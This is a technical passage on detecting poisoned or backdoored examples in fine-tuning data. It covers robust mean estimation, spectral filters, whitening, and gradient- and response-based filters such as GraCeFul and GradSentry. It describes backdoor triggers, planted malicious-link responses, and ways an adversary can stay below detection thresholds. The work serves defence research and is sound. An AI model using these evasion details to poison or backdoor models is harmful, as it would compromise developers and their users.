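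With fewer examples, chance adds an error of order √(d/n). For the Amazon set this is 0.021, as large as the error from contamination under the first assumption. For a small fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples it is 0.64, so the mean of clean data would typically be as far from the true mean as the attack would move it.

Contamination also matters less to the mean as it becomes rarer. If the adversary controls only 0.01% of the Amazon set, about 900 examples, the same attack moves the mean by 0.0064, well below the error due to chance. A robust estimate is then hardly better than the ordinary mean. The covariance matrix still reveals the attack, because the variance in one direction rises by 0.41, while chance alone would raise the top eigenvalue by only about 0.04. At such low fractions the spectral calculation is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a way to improve an average. (A model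 may, of course, learn something harmful from examples that barely move an average.)

The bounded-covariance guarantee always applies to representations scaled to length 1, but it can be weaker than the bound that already holds for the ordinary mean. An adversary who replaces a fraction ε of length-one vectors with other length-one vectors can move the ordinary mean by at most 2ε, or 0.02 at 1% contamination. The guarantee with σ = 1 allows an error of order 0.1. At this contamination level, it improves on the ordinary mean's bound only when σ is below about 0.2, which means that the variance in every direction is below about 4% of the largest possible value. A developer would have to establish this from data that may be contaminated.

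That difficulty affects the stronger guarantees even more, because they require the developer to know the clean covariance. If the data are normal and the covariance is known, the developer can rescale them, which reduces the problem to the identity-covariance case. If the covariance is unknown, the developer has to estimate it robustly too. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that recovers the whole distribution, but it needs about d²/ε² examples, or 170 billion here.

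### The computational barrier

For normal data under strong contamination, the filter's error exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of order √log(1/ε). *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap. The paper studies statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples and can only obtain averages of chosen functions over the data distribution, each to a stated precision. This class is still broad, because means, covariances, spectral methods and many search procedures all work through averages of this kind.

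Their proof hides the contamination in a single direction. In every other direction, the data are normally distributed. In the hidden one, the clean data have a shifted mean, but the adversary places the bad points so that the mean, the variance and several higher moments (averages of cubes, fourth powers and so on) match those of an unshifted normal distribution. The covariance matrix therefore shows nothing unusual. If the moments match up to the third, the algorithm has to examine the fourth moments, and in 4,096 dimensions there are 4,096⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, of them. Trying random directions doesn't help much, because the data look almost exactly normal in nearly all of them.

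Any statistical-query algorithm with an error of order ε needs a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. The proof covers one large class of algorithms, so a method outside that class could still reach this error in polynomial time. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches this error, with a running time and a sample size of about d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε).

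This barrier matters little to developers in practice. The factor √log(1/ε) is 2.1 at ε = 1% and only 3.7 at one in a million. The barrier also disappears under Huber contamination, where an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order ε. The problem is hard because the adversary can delete clean examples, which an outside contributor usually cannot do.

In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to estimate the clean covariance to within a factor of two, even with contamination. But in the same paper, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also proved that statistical-query algorithms need either nearly d² examples or exponential time, even under Huber contamination. For d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million, more than the Amazon set contains. The filter depends on the covariance to determine how much variance is normal, so this requirement is a more serious obstacle than the small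 loss of accuracy in the mean.

### Tests with few examples

Many datasets have fewer examples than their representations have dimensions, which violates the assumptions of every guarantee in the table for normal data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested about ten estimators under these conditions, starting with artificial normal data in 500 dimensions, 10% of it bad. Besides the spectral filter, the estimators included quantum entropy scoring, a variant that scores each point in all directions at once and gives more weight to directions with high variance. The errors were as follows.

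| Estimator | 500 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, usual bound | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected bound | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual bound | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected bound | 1.04 | 1.70 |

With the usual bound, both filters were much worse than doing nothing. The bound at 10% contamination is 1.69. But when there are as many dimensions as examples, the top eigenvalue of perfectly clean data is about 4, since the eigenvector can follow chance fluctuations in any of 500 directions. The filters therefore never found the data acceptable and went on deleting until only a few points remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced the bound with

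(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t = 10 makes a false alarm very unlikely. The corrected filters had almost the same error as the mean of the clean points alone, which is as much as anyone could ask of them.

The corrected bound is still useful for a fairly small fine-tuning set. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 3.0. The attack in the worked example has a variance of more than 40, so it would exceed the bound. An adversary who controls 1% of the data and stays below the bound can't move the mean by more than 0.18.

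Anderson and Phillips also tested the filter on real embeddings. They generated 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means a branch of study, and extracted the representation of the word from four small language models (MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT), with 384 to 768 dimensions. They then tried to estimate the mean for the first meaning from 400 examples, of which up to 45% had the second. Even with the corrected bound, the spectral filter failed badly on all four models, and it did worse than the ordinary mean when there was no contamination. The likely cause is the covariance. The embeddings had been rescaled to the right total variance, but this doesn't make the variance equal in every direction, and the filter treats naturally high variance in any direction as a sign of contamination.

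Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean mean on all four models, but only after Anderson and Phillips added a rule to stop it once it had removed twice the expected share of bad points. Lee and Valiant's method, which makes a rough first estimate of the mean and then discounts or removes the points farthest from it, also did well. This is a form of pruning by distance, and it had often done no better than the ordinary mean on the artificial data, where the bad points lay at the same distance as the clean ones. It probably did well on the embeddings because the bad points were sentences on a different subject, branches of study instead of land, and nobody had placed them at the distance that would most distort the estimate.

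Anderson and Phillips also ran an experiment closer to the problem of mixed tasks. They made artificial clean data from three equal groups with different means and added a cluster of bad points beyond them. Several methods that had done well on a single group, including the spectral filter, became much less accurate as contamination increased. Anderson and Phillips suspect that these methods were removing one of the clean groups.

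In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested the estimators on larger language models and measured the effect on behaviour. Steering changes a model's behaviour without further training by adding a vector to its internal representations as it runs. The vector is usually the difference between the mean representations of two groups of responses, one with some trait, such as a desire for power, and one without it. Bad examples can affect the vector only by changing these two means, so steering tests the second premise unusually directly.

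The experiments used 800 pairs of responses for each of six traits, and models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families with three to seven billion parameters. Contamination of up to 10 or 20% had little effect even with ordinary means, so a robust estimator would have had little to repair at the much lower fractions typical of fine-tuning data. Above that level, swapped labels weakened the steering, and examples of a different trait could introduce that trait as well.

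Most of the robust estimators made almost no difference. Quantum entropy scoring, the best method on the word embeddings, often found no outliers at all. Lee and Valiant's method was the exception and removed most of the damage in most cases, but it failed when the planted trait resembled the intended one. When Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues contaminated examples of wealth-seeking with examples of power-seeking, the method treated the genuine examples as the outliers, and its estimate was closer to the planted trait than the ordinary mean was.

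They attribute the poor results to representations that don't follow a normal distribution, and probably also to having fewer examples than dimensions. Two further experiments used about 8,000 pairs, which is more than the number of dimensions. The results varied less from run to run, but Lee and Valiant's method still removed only part of the damage.

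## Estimating well versus finding the bad examples

The third premise is that a filter can tell bad examples from good ones. The spectral filter's guarantees don't establish this, because they concern the mean of the data and allow the filter to misclassify many individual examples.

A developer with a contaminated dataset may have any of three goals. Estimation means calculating a statistic, such as the mean, that is close to its value for the clean data. Testing means deciding whether the dataset contains any bad examples. Identification means finding which examples are bad. People usually expect a filter to identify bad examples, but most of the theory is about estimation, and success at one goal doesn't imply success at another.

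### Three goals of different difficulty

Estimation can succeed where identification is impossible. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a hundred bad points among 10,000 would move the mean by only about 0.06 if they lay in random directions, at the same distance as the clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane note that it may be impossible, even in principle, to distinguish such points from clean ones. (Their text could still teach a model something harmful.)

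Identifying bad points is hard even when they move the mean. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that a typical bad point may be about as long as a clean one and about as far from its nearest neighbours, so nobody can identify it by examining it alone. Seeing that many points lean slightly in the same direction requires examining the whole dataset.

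Testing usually needs less data than estimation. According to Canonne and colleagues, deciding whether the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution is zero or at least a distance a from zero takes about √d/a² examples, while estimating the mean to within a distance a takes about d/a². With d = 4,096 and a = 0.5, testing takes 256 examples and estimation takes 16,384, ignoring constant factors. A developer who knows the mean of trusted data could use such a test to check whether the mean of a new batch differs from it.

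The simplest test compares the length of the sample mean with a threshold. It works on clean data, but Canonne and colleagues point out that a single corrupted example can make it give the wrong answer, even after obvious outliers are removed. With 256 examples, chance alone gives the sample mean a length of about 4, and a true shift of 0.5 raises this only to about 4.03. An adversary who has seen the data can raise it to 4.25 by placing one point 64 units out in the direction of the chance error.

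A test can also detect that a dataset contains unusual values even when they can't be identified. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a large set of standard normal values, a few of which have a higher mean. They found that some shifts are too rare and weak for any test to detect. Stronger shifts can be detected, but it is possible to estimate which values have shifted only beyond a further boundary. Their test, higher criticism, counts the values above many different cutoffs and compares each count with the number expected by chance.

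*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports a simulation of a million values, of which 1,000 had a mean of 2 instead of 0. The test scores with and without the shifted values were well separated. For weak shifts like this one, the most informative cutoff is twice the shift, which here is 4. About 32 unshifted values would exceed 4 by chance, along with about 23 shifted values. This excess is four times the typical chance fluctuation, so something is clearly wrong with the data. But a developer who removed everything above 4 would catch only 2% of the shifted values, and most of the removed values would be clean.

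### What a spectral filter may keep and discard

A spectral filter stops once the top eigenvalue is small enough, which may happen before it has removed anything. Suppose 1% of a very large normal dataset is bad and lies 3.5 units from the clean mean in one direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 1.12. This is below the bound of 1.14 from the earlier example, so the filter stops immediately. Its estimate of the mean is off by 0.035, well within the guarantee of about 0.08, but its recall is zero.

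The filter may also discard clean examples. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) counts two kinds of mistake, bad examples kept and clean examples removed, and proves that a round of filtering doesn't increase the expected total. If a dataset has 100 bad examples and the filter removes 50 of them along with 50 clean ones, the total is still 100, which is consistent with the guarantee even though half of the bad examples remain.

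Some versions of the filter use randomness. The standard routine in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023) draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score and removes every point that scores above it. Suppose the 1% of bad points form a tight cluster 10 units out and score about 98. Any threshold below 98 removes them all. In five runs out of six, the threshold is above 16, and the filter removes fewer than one clean example in 10,000. But in about one run in a hundred, the threshold is below 1, and the filter removes nearly a third or more of the clean data. Averaged over all runs, it removes about as many clean examples as bad ones.

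Filtering out some ordinary clean points is acceptable when estimating a mean, because losing them hardly changes it. But the filter is a poor way to identify individual bad examples, since two runs on the same data can give very different lists.

### The covariance of a mixture

Whether a filter can find a group of bad examples depends on how much the group changes the covariance. Let the clean examples have mean μ and covariance Σ₁, and let the bad ones have mean μ + δ and covariance Σ₂. Here δ is a vector, the shift from the clean mean to the bad one. The mean of the whole dataset is

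(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + δ) = μ + εδ.

The clean mean therefore differs from the overall mean by −εδ, and the bad mean differs from it by (1 − ε)δ. Measured around the overall mean, the clean examples have an average squared spread of Σ₁ + ε²δδᵀ, and the bad ones have Σ₂ + (1 − ε)²δδᵀ. Weighting these by the sizes of the two groups gives

(1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + [(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)²]δδᵀ.

The terms in the square brackets share the factor ε(1 − ε), and what remains is ε + (1 − ε) = 1. The covariance of the mixture is therefore

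(1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The last term adds variance ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² in the direction of the shift and none at right angles to it. For a fixed shift, the added variance shrinks almost in proportion to ε. A group shifted by 10 units adds 9 to the variance if it makes up 10% of the data, but only 0.1 if it makes up 0.1%. If the group becomes a hundred times rarer, the shift must be about ten times longer to add the same variance.

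### A gap that separates the groups

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this formula to find a gap large enough for identification. They assume that the clean and the bad examples each have variance at most σ² in every direction. If

‖δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cutoff t that nearly separates the groups along the top eigenvector of the mixture. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the overall mean, and fewer than a fraction ε of the bad ones lie nearer.

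In the proof, the extra variance from the shift is large compared with σ², so the top eigenvector must point roughly along δ. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many points can lie far from their group's mean, so most of each group falls on its own side of the cutoff. Because the inequality holds for any distribution with bounded variance, the result is general but requires a large shift relative to σ².

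With σ = 1, the required gap is about 7.7 at ε = 10% and about 77 at ε = 0.1%. Tran and colleagues call the constants "somewhat arbitrary", and their proof drops a small term. Restoring that term raises the constant from 6 to about 7.4 at ε = 10%, which makes the gap 8.6. At ε = 0.1%, a constant of about 5 is enough.

Bad points separated by a gap of 77 would be obvious from distance alone, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all clean points with unit variance lie within 66 units of their mean. The finite-sample version of the result replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the required gaps to 10 and 100. It also requires on the order of d log(n)/ε examples, or about 17 million for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, ignoring a constant factor.

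Even when the groups are separable in this sense, about half of the flagged examples may be clean. Among 100,000 examples with 100 bad ones, the cutoff catches all or nearly all of the bad examples but may also flag almost 100 clean ones. The clean ones could have the highest scores, so a developer who removed only the top 100 might remove hardly any of the bad examples. It is therefore safer to remove more examples than the suspected number of bad ones.

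The result also assumes one group of bad examples. If there are several in perpendicular directions, a ranking along the top eigenvector can miss all but one. Dong and colleagues designed quantum entropy scoring for this case. It gives example xᵢ the score

(xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m), with U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ),

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the data and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With α = 0, the score depends only on the distance from the mean. As α grows, it approaches the usual score along the top eigenvector. Suppose two bad groups raise the variance to 3 and 2.9 in perpendicular directions, and it is 1 in all others. With α = 4, the second of these directions gets two thirds of the weight of the first, while an ordinary direction gets 0.03% of it.

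### When chance hides the shift

The covariance formula describes an unlimited amount of data. In a finite sample, chance also stretches the cloud in some directions. For clean data with variance 1, d = 1,000 dimensions and n = 50,000 examples, the top eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(d/n))² = 1.30.

A shifted group has to compete with these accidental directions. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that the outcome changes abruptly at a threshold. In the present case, the top eigenvalue reveals the shift only if

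ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² > √(d/n) = 0.14.

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue is the same as it would be for clean data. Above it, the eigenvalue separates from the rest and the top eigenvector begins to turn towards the shift. The extra variance can be as small as 0.14, although chance alone produces 0.30, because the eigenvector can tilt away from the shift to pick up some of the chance variance as well. (Baik and colleagues themselves wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the exact value.)

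The shift is detectable from the eigenvalue only if it is longer than about 1.25 at ε = 10%, or about 12 at ε = 0.1%. Both figures are about a sixth of what the separation result requires, mainly because they assume much more regular data and only concern whether the shift is detectable.

The original proof covers complex-valued normal data, in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples grow together. It assumes that all but a few eigenvalues of the true covariance are 1. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended the result for eigenvalues to real data that need not be normal. In one simulation they built the data from coin flips, with only 100 dimensions and 200 examples. The theory predicted a top eigenvalue of 4.67, and they observed 4.71.

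A group of shifted examples differs slightly from a cloud with one long axis. The closest match is the model in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011), which adds a fixed pattern to a table of random noise. Here the pattern is the shift, which appears only in the rows of the bad examples. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector has no correlation with the shift, and ranking examples along it finds the bad ones no better than guessing.

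For normal data with d = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the formulas in these two papers give the following results. The last column is the distance between the two groups along the top eigenvector, in standard deviations of the clean examples.

| Contamination fraction | Length of the shift | Top eigenvalue | Distance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.30 | about 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.44 | 1.8 |
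| 10% | 5 | 3.28 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1.30 | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 1.31 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 1.33 | 11.2 |

With 10% contamination and a shift of 2, it is easy to detect that the data contains bad examples but hard to identify them. Chance moves the top eigenvalue by only a few thousandths, so a value of 1.44 is clear evidence that something is wrong. But the good and bad examples overlap so much that if the developer removes the 10% with the highest scores, only about 40% of the removed examples are bad.

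With 0.1% contamination, the order reverses. At a shift of 13, the top eigenvalue is barely higher than it would be by chance, yet the fifty bad examples lie almost seven standard deviations from the clean ones along the top eigenvector. A developer who suspects rare contamination should therefore look at the individual scores even if the eigenvalue seems normal. With only fifty bad examples, the change at the threshold is probably more gradual than in the formulas.

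The threshold takes a simple form if k is the number of bad examples and k is small compared with n. The shift has to be longer than

(dn)^(1/4)/√k.

Adding clean data makes a fixed number of bad examples harder to detect, and a hundred times as much data roughly triples the shift needed to detect them. With 4,096 dimensions, 900 bad examples in the Amazon set would need a shift of about 14.6. Ten bad examples among 1,010, as in the Guatemala attack, would need about 14.3, although they make up a hundred times larger a fraction of their dataset.

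These limits apply to the top eigenvector, and another method may do better. At ε = 0.1%, the top eigenvector does not reveal a shift of 11, but the shift raises a bad example's squared distance to the clean mean from about 1,000 to 1,121. That is 2.7 standard deviations above the clean average, enough to make many of the bad examples suspicious. An adversary can avoid this by making the bad examples vary slightly less in other directions.

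The larger difficulty is that real representations don't have equal variance in every direction. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) extends the theory to clean data with a more general covariance. A threshold still exists, but it depends on the clean covariance, which the developer has to know or estimate.

### Why most flagged examples can be clean

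Suppose that a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 250 bad ones, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags about 238 of the bad examples. It also flags 5% of the 99,750 clean ones, which is about 4,988. Only about 4.5% of the flagged examples are bad. In general, with recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = rε / (rε + f(1 − ε)).

When ε is small, a filter's precision depends much more on its false-positive rate than on its recall. Perfect recall would raise precision here to only 4.8%. To reach 50%, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.24%, a twentieth of its current rate.

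The statistician John Tukey told a story about the same mistake. A young researcher ran 250 tests and was proud to find 11 results significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested judging the tests together, using

√N · (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95),

where N is the number of tests and a value of 2 or more suggests a real effect. For the young researcher it is −0.43.

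The same formula shows that a filter with low precision can still serve as a test for contamination. The filter in the example flags 5,225 examples, compared with 5,000 if the data were clean, and Tukey's score is 3.3. This is fairly strong evidence of contamination, even though more than 95% of the flagged examples are clean. But the test depends on knowing the false-positive rate very accurately. If the rate were really 5.2%, clean data would produce 5,200 flags and nearly the same score.

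Donoho and Jin describe this problem in genetics, where the results for unaffected genes often don't follow the distribution that theory predicts. They tested whether any of 3,571 genes differed between two types of leukaemia. Under the theoretical distribution, the probability of getting a test score as high as theirs by chance was about 0.00005. When they estimated that probability by shuffling the data, it was about 0.01.

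### When losing clean examples is acceptable

A filter with low precision can still be useful. After removing the flagged examples, the developer in the example has about 94,800 left, of which 12 or 13 are bad. Filtering has reduced the contamination fraction from 0.25% to 0.013% and removed 5% of the clean data. If the lost examples were a random selection, the chance error of an estimated mean would rise by less than 3%.

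Tran and colleagues accepted a much lower precision than their separability definition allows. They trained an image classifier on ten labels with 5,000 images each and added 250 poisoned images to one label. A defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the paper's algorithm removes the 375 images with the highest scores from every label. It removes 3,750 images in total, and at least 93% of them are clean. After retraining, the classifier was still right on 92 to 93% of ordinary test images, the same as a classifier trained on clean data.

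A developer may also treat the flagged examples as a shortlist. Reading 5,225 examples at one a minute takes about 87 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take nearly 1,700. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the list to about 475 examples, nearly half of them bad, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. That assumption is optimistic, because two filters that both look for unusual examples tend to flag the same clean ones.

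A precision of 4.5% is too low for finding out who poisoned the data, since more than nineteen in twenty accusations would be wrong. Testing each supplier's batch as a whole may be more useful. If a batch fails a reliable test, the developer can leave it out without deciding which of its examples are bad.

The harm from discarding clean data also depends on which examples are lost. A filter that removed 5% of clean examples at random would remove about 15 of Olmo 3's 290 identity prompts. But a filter that targets unusual examples could remove all 290 even if its overall false-positive rate were only 0.013%. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate separately for each task, especially the small ones.

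## Outlier filters for language models and the cases they catch

A filter can find harmful examples only if they differ from the others in whatever it measures. A poisoned example may look ordinary as text but produce unusual internal representations in a network. Testing the third premise on real data therefore requires checking in which space harmful examples are outliers. Researchers have looked for outliers in raw inputs, internal representations, the words of responses and the gradients that examples produce.

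### Representations of images

Tran and colleagues built their spectral-signature pipeline for image classifiers in 2018. It trains a network on the suspect data and records each training image's representation at a late layer. Within each label, it scores the images along the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, as the spectral filter does. It then removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is one and a half times the number the developer thinks an attacker could have planted.

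In one attack, the poisoned images were planes with a single grey pixel added, labelled "bird". The method failed on raw pixels because the variation between images hid the added pixel. The signal was far stronger in the trained network, because the pixel was the only feature that marked a plane as a bird. The poisoned planes raised the largest singular value of the birds' representations, a measure of their spread in the top direction, by 35%. In a similar attack with cars labelled as cats, the increase was 85%.

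The filter usually missed few of the 250 or 500 poisoned images, and often none. In the worst case, 57 of 250 survived, in an attack whose backdoor had worked on only 74% of test images. The second-worst case, with 24 survivors, involved the second-weakest backdoor. A network that has only partly learned a backdoor probably doesn't represent it very distinctly. The 57 survivors did little harm, since the backdoor worked on 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

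Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", to test whether a more varied clean class would hide the poison. The filter still removed every poisoned car image from that class. This is encouraging for mixed data, but a fine-tuning set mixes far more than two kinds of example and usually has no labels to separate them.

### Whitening

The top eigenvector points towards the poison only if the poison causes more variance than anything else. Suppose clean representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the examples are poisoned and lie 8 units out in the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 1.63. The top eigenvector still points in the first direction, so ranking examples along it doesn't help identify the poisoned ones.

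Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, dealt with this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have variance 1 in every direction. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance, each representation z becomes

Σ̂^(−1/2) (z − μ̂).

In the example, the two variances become 1 and 1.63, and the top eigenvector now points toward the poison. The estimates have to be robust because whitening with the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data would set both variances to 1 and erase the signal.

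According to Hayase and colleagues, earlier methods based on representations worked only when a large share of the data was corrupted, while SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for the approach in a simplified setting. The spectral filter probably failed on Anderson and Phillips's word embeddings because the embeddings had very unequal variances, a problem that whitening also addresses. But a robust covariance estimate in 4,096 dimensions needs about 17 million examples. A developer with less data would first have to reduce the representations to perhaps a hundred dimensions, and could lose the direction that distinguishes the corrupted examples.

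### Clustering the activations

Activation clustering looks for a separate group of examples instead of a direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every example. They reduced these vectors to a few dimensions and split the examples of each label into two clusters with k-means, which tries to minimize the spread within clusters. In one test, on film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The poisoned reviews formed a distinct cluster among those labelled negative.

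K-means always returns two clusters, even if the data are clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three tests:

- Train a new network without the cluster and see whether it gives the removed examples a different label.
- Compare the sizes, since clean data tended to split into roughly equal halves and poisoned data into a large and a small part.
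- Measure how well two clusters fit the data at all, using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other.

These tests depend on k-means isolating the poison, which becomes less likely as the poison becomes rarer. Separating a poisoned fraction ε, shifted by δ from the clean data, reduces the variance within the clusters by ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖², which is the variance the shift added. Splitting normally distributed clean data with variance 1 through the middle reduces it by 2/π, or about 0.64. K-means will therefore tend to cut the clean data in half unless the poison is more than about 2.7 standard deviations away at ε = 10%, 8 at 1%, or 25 at 0.1%.

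A subtle trigger can also reduce the distance between poisoned and clean representations. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. Spectral signatures usually worked against such triggers, although the grey pixel produced their worst result.

### The words of the response

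A classifier outputs one label, while a language model outputs text, which gives a filter more to examine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* that poisoned examples show a clearer pattern in their responses than in their prompts. Their tests of older defences support this. One defence, which looks for words that make a prompt less predictable, caught every example with a rare trigger word but also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean ones. Another translates each prompt into a second language and back to remove the trigger. In one test it removed nearly 99% of the triggers, yet the attack still succeeded 72% of the time because the malicious responses remained in the data.

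Their own filter has two stages. In the first, a small reference model answers each prompt. The filter splits the recorded response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. It flags the example if any sentence's share is under 10%. This catches a sentence such as "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation, but it also flags many good translations that use different words from the reference. This stage alone caught nearly all the poison and flagged 11 to 15% of the clean translations.

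The second stage turns each suspicious response into a vector with one number per word. This number, called TF-IDF, is the word's frequency in the response multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in few responses. In the simplest version, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all responses to those containing the word. K-means then groups the vectors into at most ten clusters. Responses that share a planted sentence lie close together, so the filter treats the most scattered cluster as clean and discards the rest.

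In the main experiments, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, the filter caught at least 96% of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate that rounded to zero. The attacks' success rate on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fell from 80–99% to zero. The first stage was essential when poison was rare. With 1% of the examples poisoned and a particular sentence structure as the trigger, clustering alone flagged 44% of the clean data, roughly what one would expect from an algorithm that splits clean data in half. With 2% or 5% poisoned, it flagged almost none of the clean data.

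The filter depends on the data containing poison and on the clean responses varying more than the poisoned ones. It discarded 9.4% of the examples in the question-answering set when none were poisoned. Its first stage also needs tasks with a limited range of good answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that responses to open-ended requests are still difficult to judge. Such requests make up much of a typical instruction dataset.

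### Clustering the gradients

Two other filters examine the gradient of each example at the output layer, where the model turns its last representation into scores for every token in its vocabulary. The gradient there has a simple form. For a response of T tokens it is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the model's representation at position t, pₜ lists the probabilities it gives to all possible tokens, and eₜ has a 1 for the recorded token and 0 for the others. If many examples end with the same planted words, their gradients all push up the scores of the same tokens. The push is strong as long as the model considers those words unlikely.

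GraCeFul, the method that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced, turns this into a filter in four steps:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of each example separately, before any fine-tuning.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table of numbers as a sum of waves, and keep the slowest-varying 1/64 of them.
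3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers per example.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the planted response was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. They describe a backdoor as a many-to-one mapping, because many different questions lead to one planted output, while clean questions lead to many different answers. With 10% of the data poisoned, GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples on three question-answering datasets and 87 to 89% on the fourth, WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. The attack success rate fell to zero on all four. When the filter used gradients from the model's first layer instead of its last, the attack success rate was still 60 to 99%, which fits the idea that the filter detects the planted output and not the trigger.

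Chen, Zhang and colleagues retested GraCeFul with less poison and with several triggers at once. On one translation dataset with three trigger words, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. With a single sentence structure as the trigger, it found 98% and stopped the attack. The researchers attribute the failures partly to an assumption that there is only one trigger. GraCeFul always sorts examples into two clusters, so it has no obvious way to handle several poisoned groups.

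Storing the gradients is also difficult. Even the reduced gradient of Llama-2-7B has about two million numbers per example, or 8 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The nine million examples in the Amazon set would need more than 70 terabytes unless the developer compressed each gradient as it was computed.

### The spectral entropy of one gradient

GradSentry, the filter of Zhao and colleagues, avoids comparing gradients with each other. It calculates one score from each example's gradient matrix and stores only that. The score is based on the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. GradSentry takes the k = 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p₁₆, and computes the normalised entropy

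H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

If one singular value dominates, H is close to 0. Four equal values and twelve zeros give 0.5, and sixteen equal values give 1. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones. The filter fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and puts its threshold in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks. If it finds no clear valley, it sets the threshold at 0.7.

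Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example spreads its gradient over more directions because it teaches both the normal task and the link between trigger and output. Response length may be a simpler explanation. Each token of the response adds one term to the sum in the formula for G, so a three-token response gives at most three nonzero singular values, and H can't exceed 0.40. Answers in these datasets are often a name or a few words, while the planted invitation adds about a dozen tokens. GradSentry may therefore be largely detecting longer responses. If so, it would miss a short wrong answer and might flag many of the long, legitimate responses in a general instruction dataset.

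The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 3,401 examples from WebQA and 5,000 each from FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ. The triggers in the four attacks were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style. Each attack poisoned 10% of the examples with the same invitation to click a link. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 50% and nearly 100% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the success rate fell to zero. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the Amazon set would take about 50 to 125 hours on one processor, or more if its examples are longer.

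The choice of layer matters here too. With gradients from most of the middle layers, the filter had a recall of 100% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 18%, the same as if it had flagged the entire dataset.

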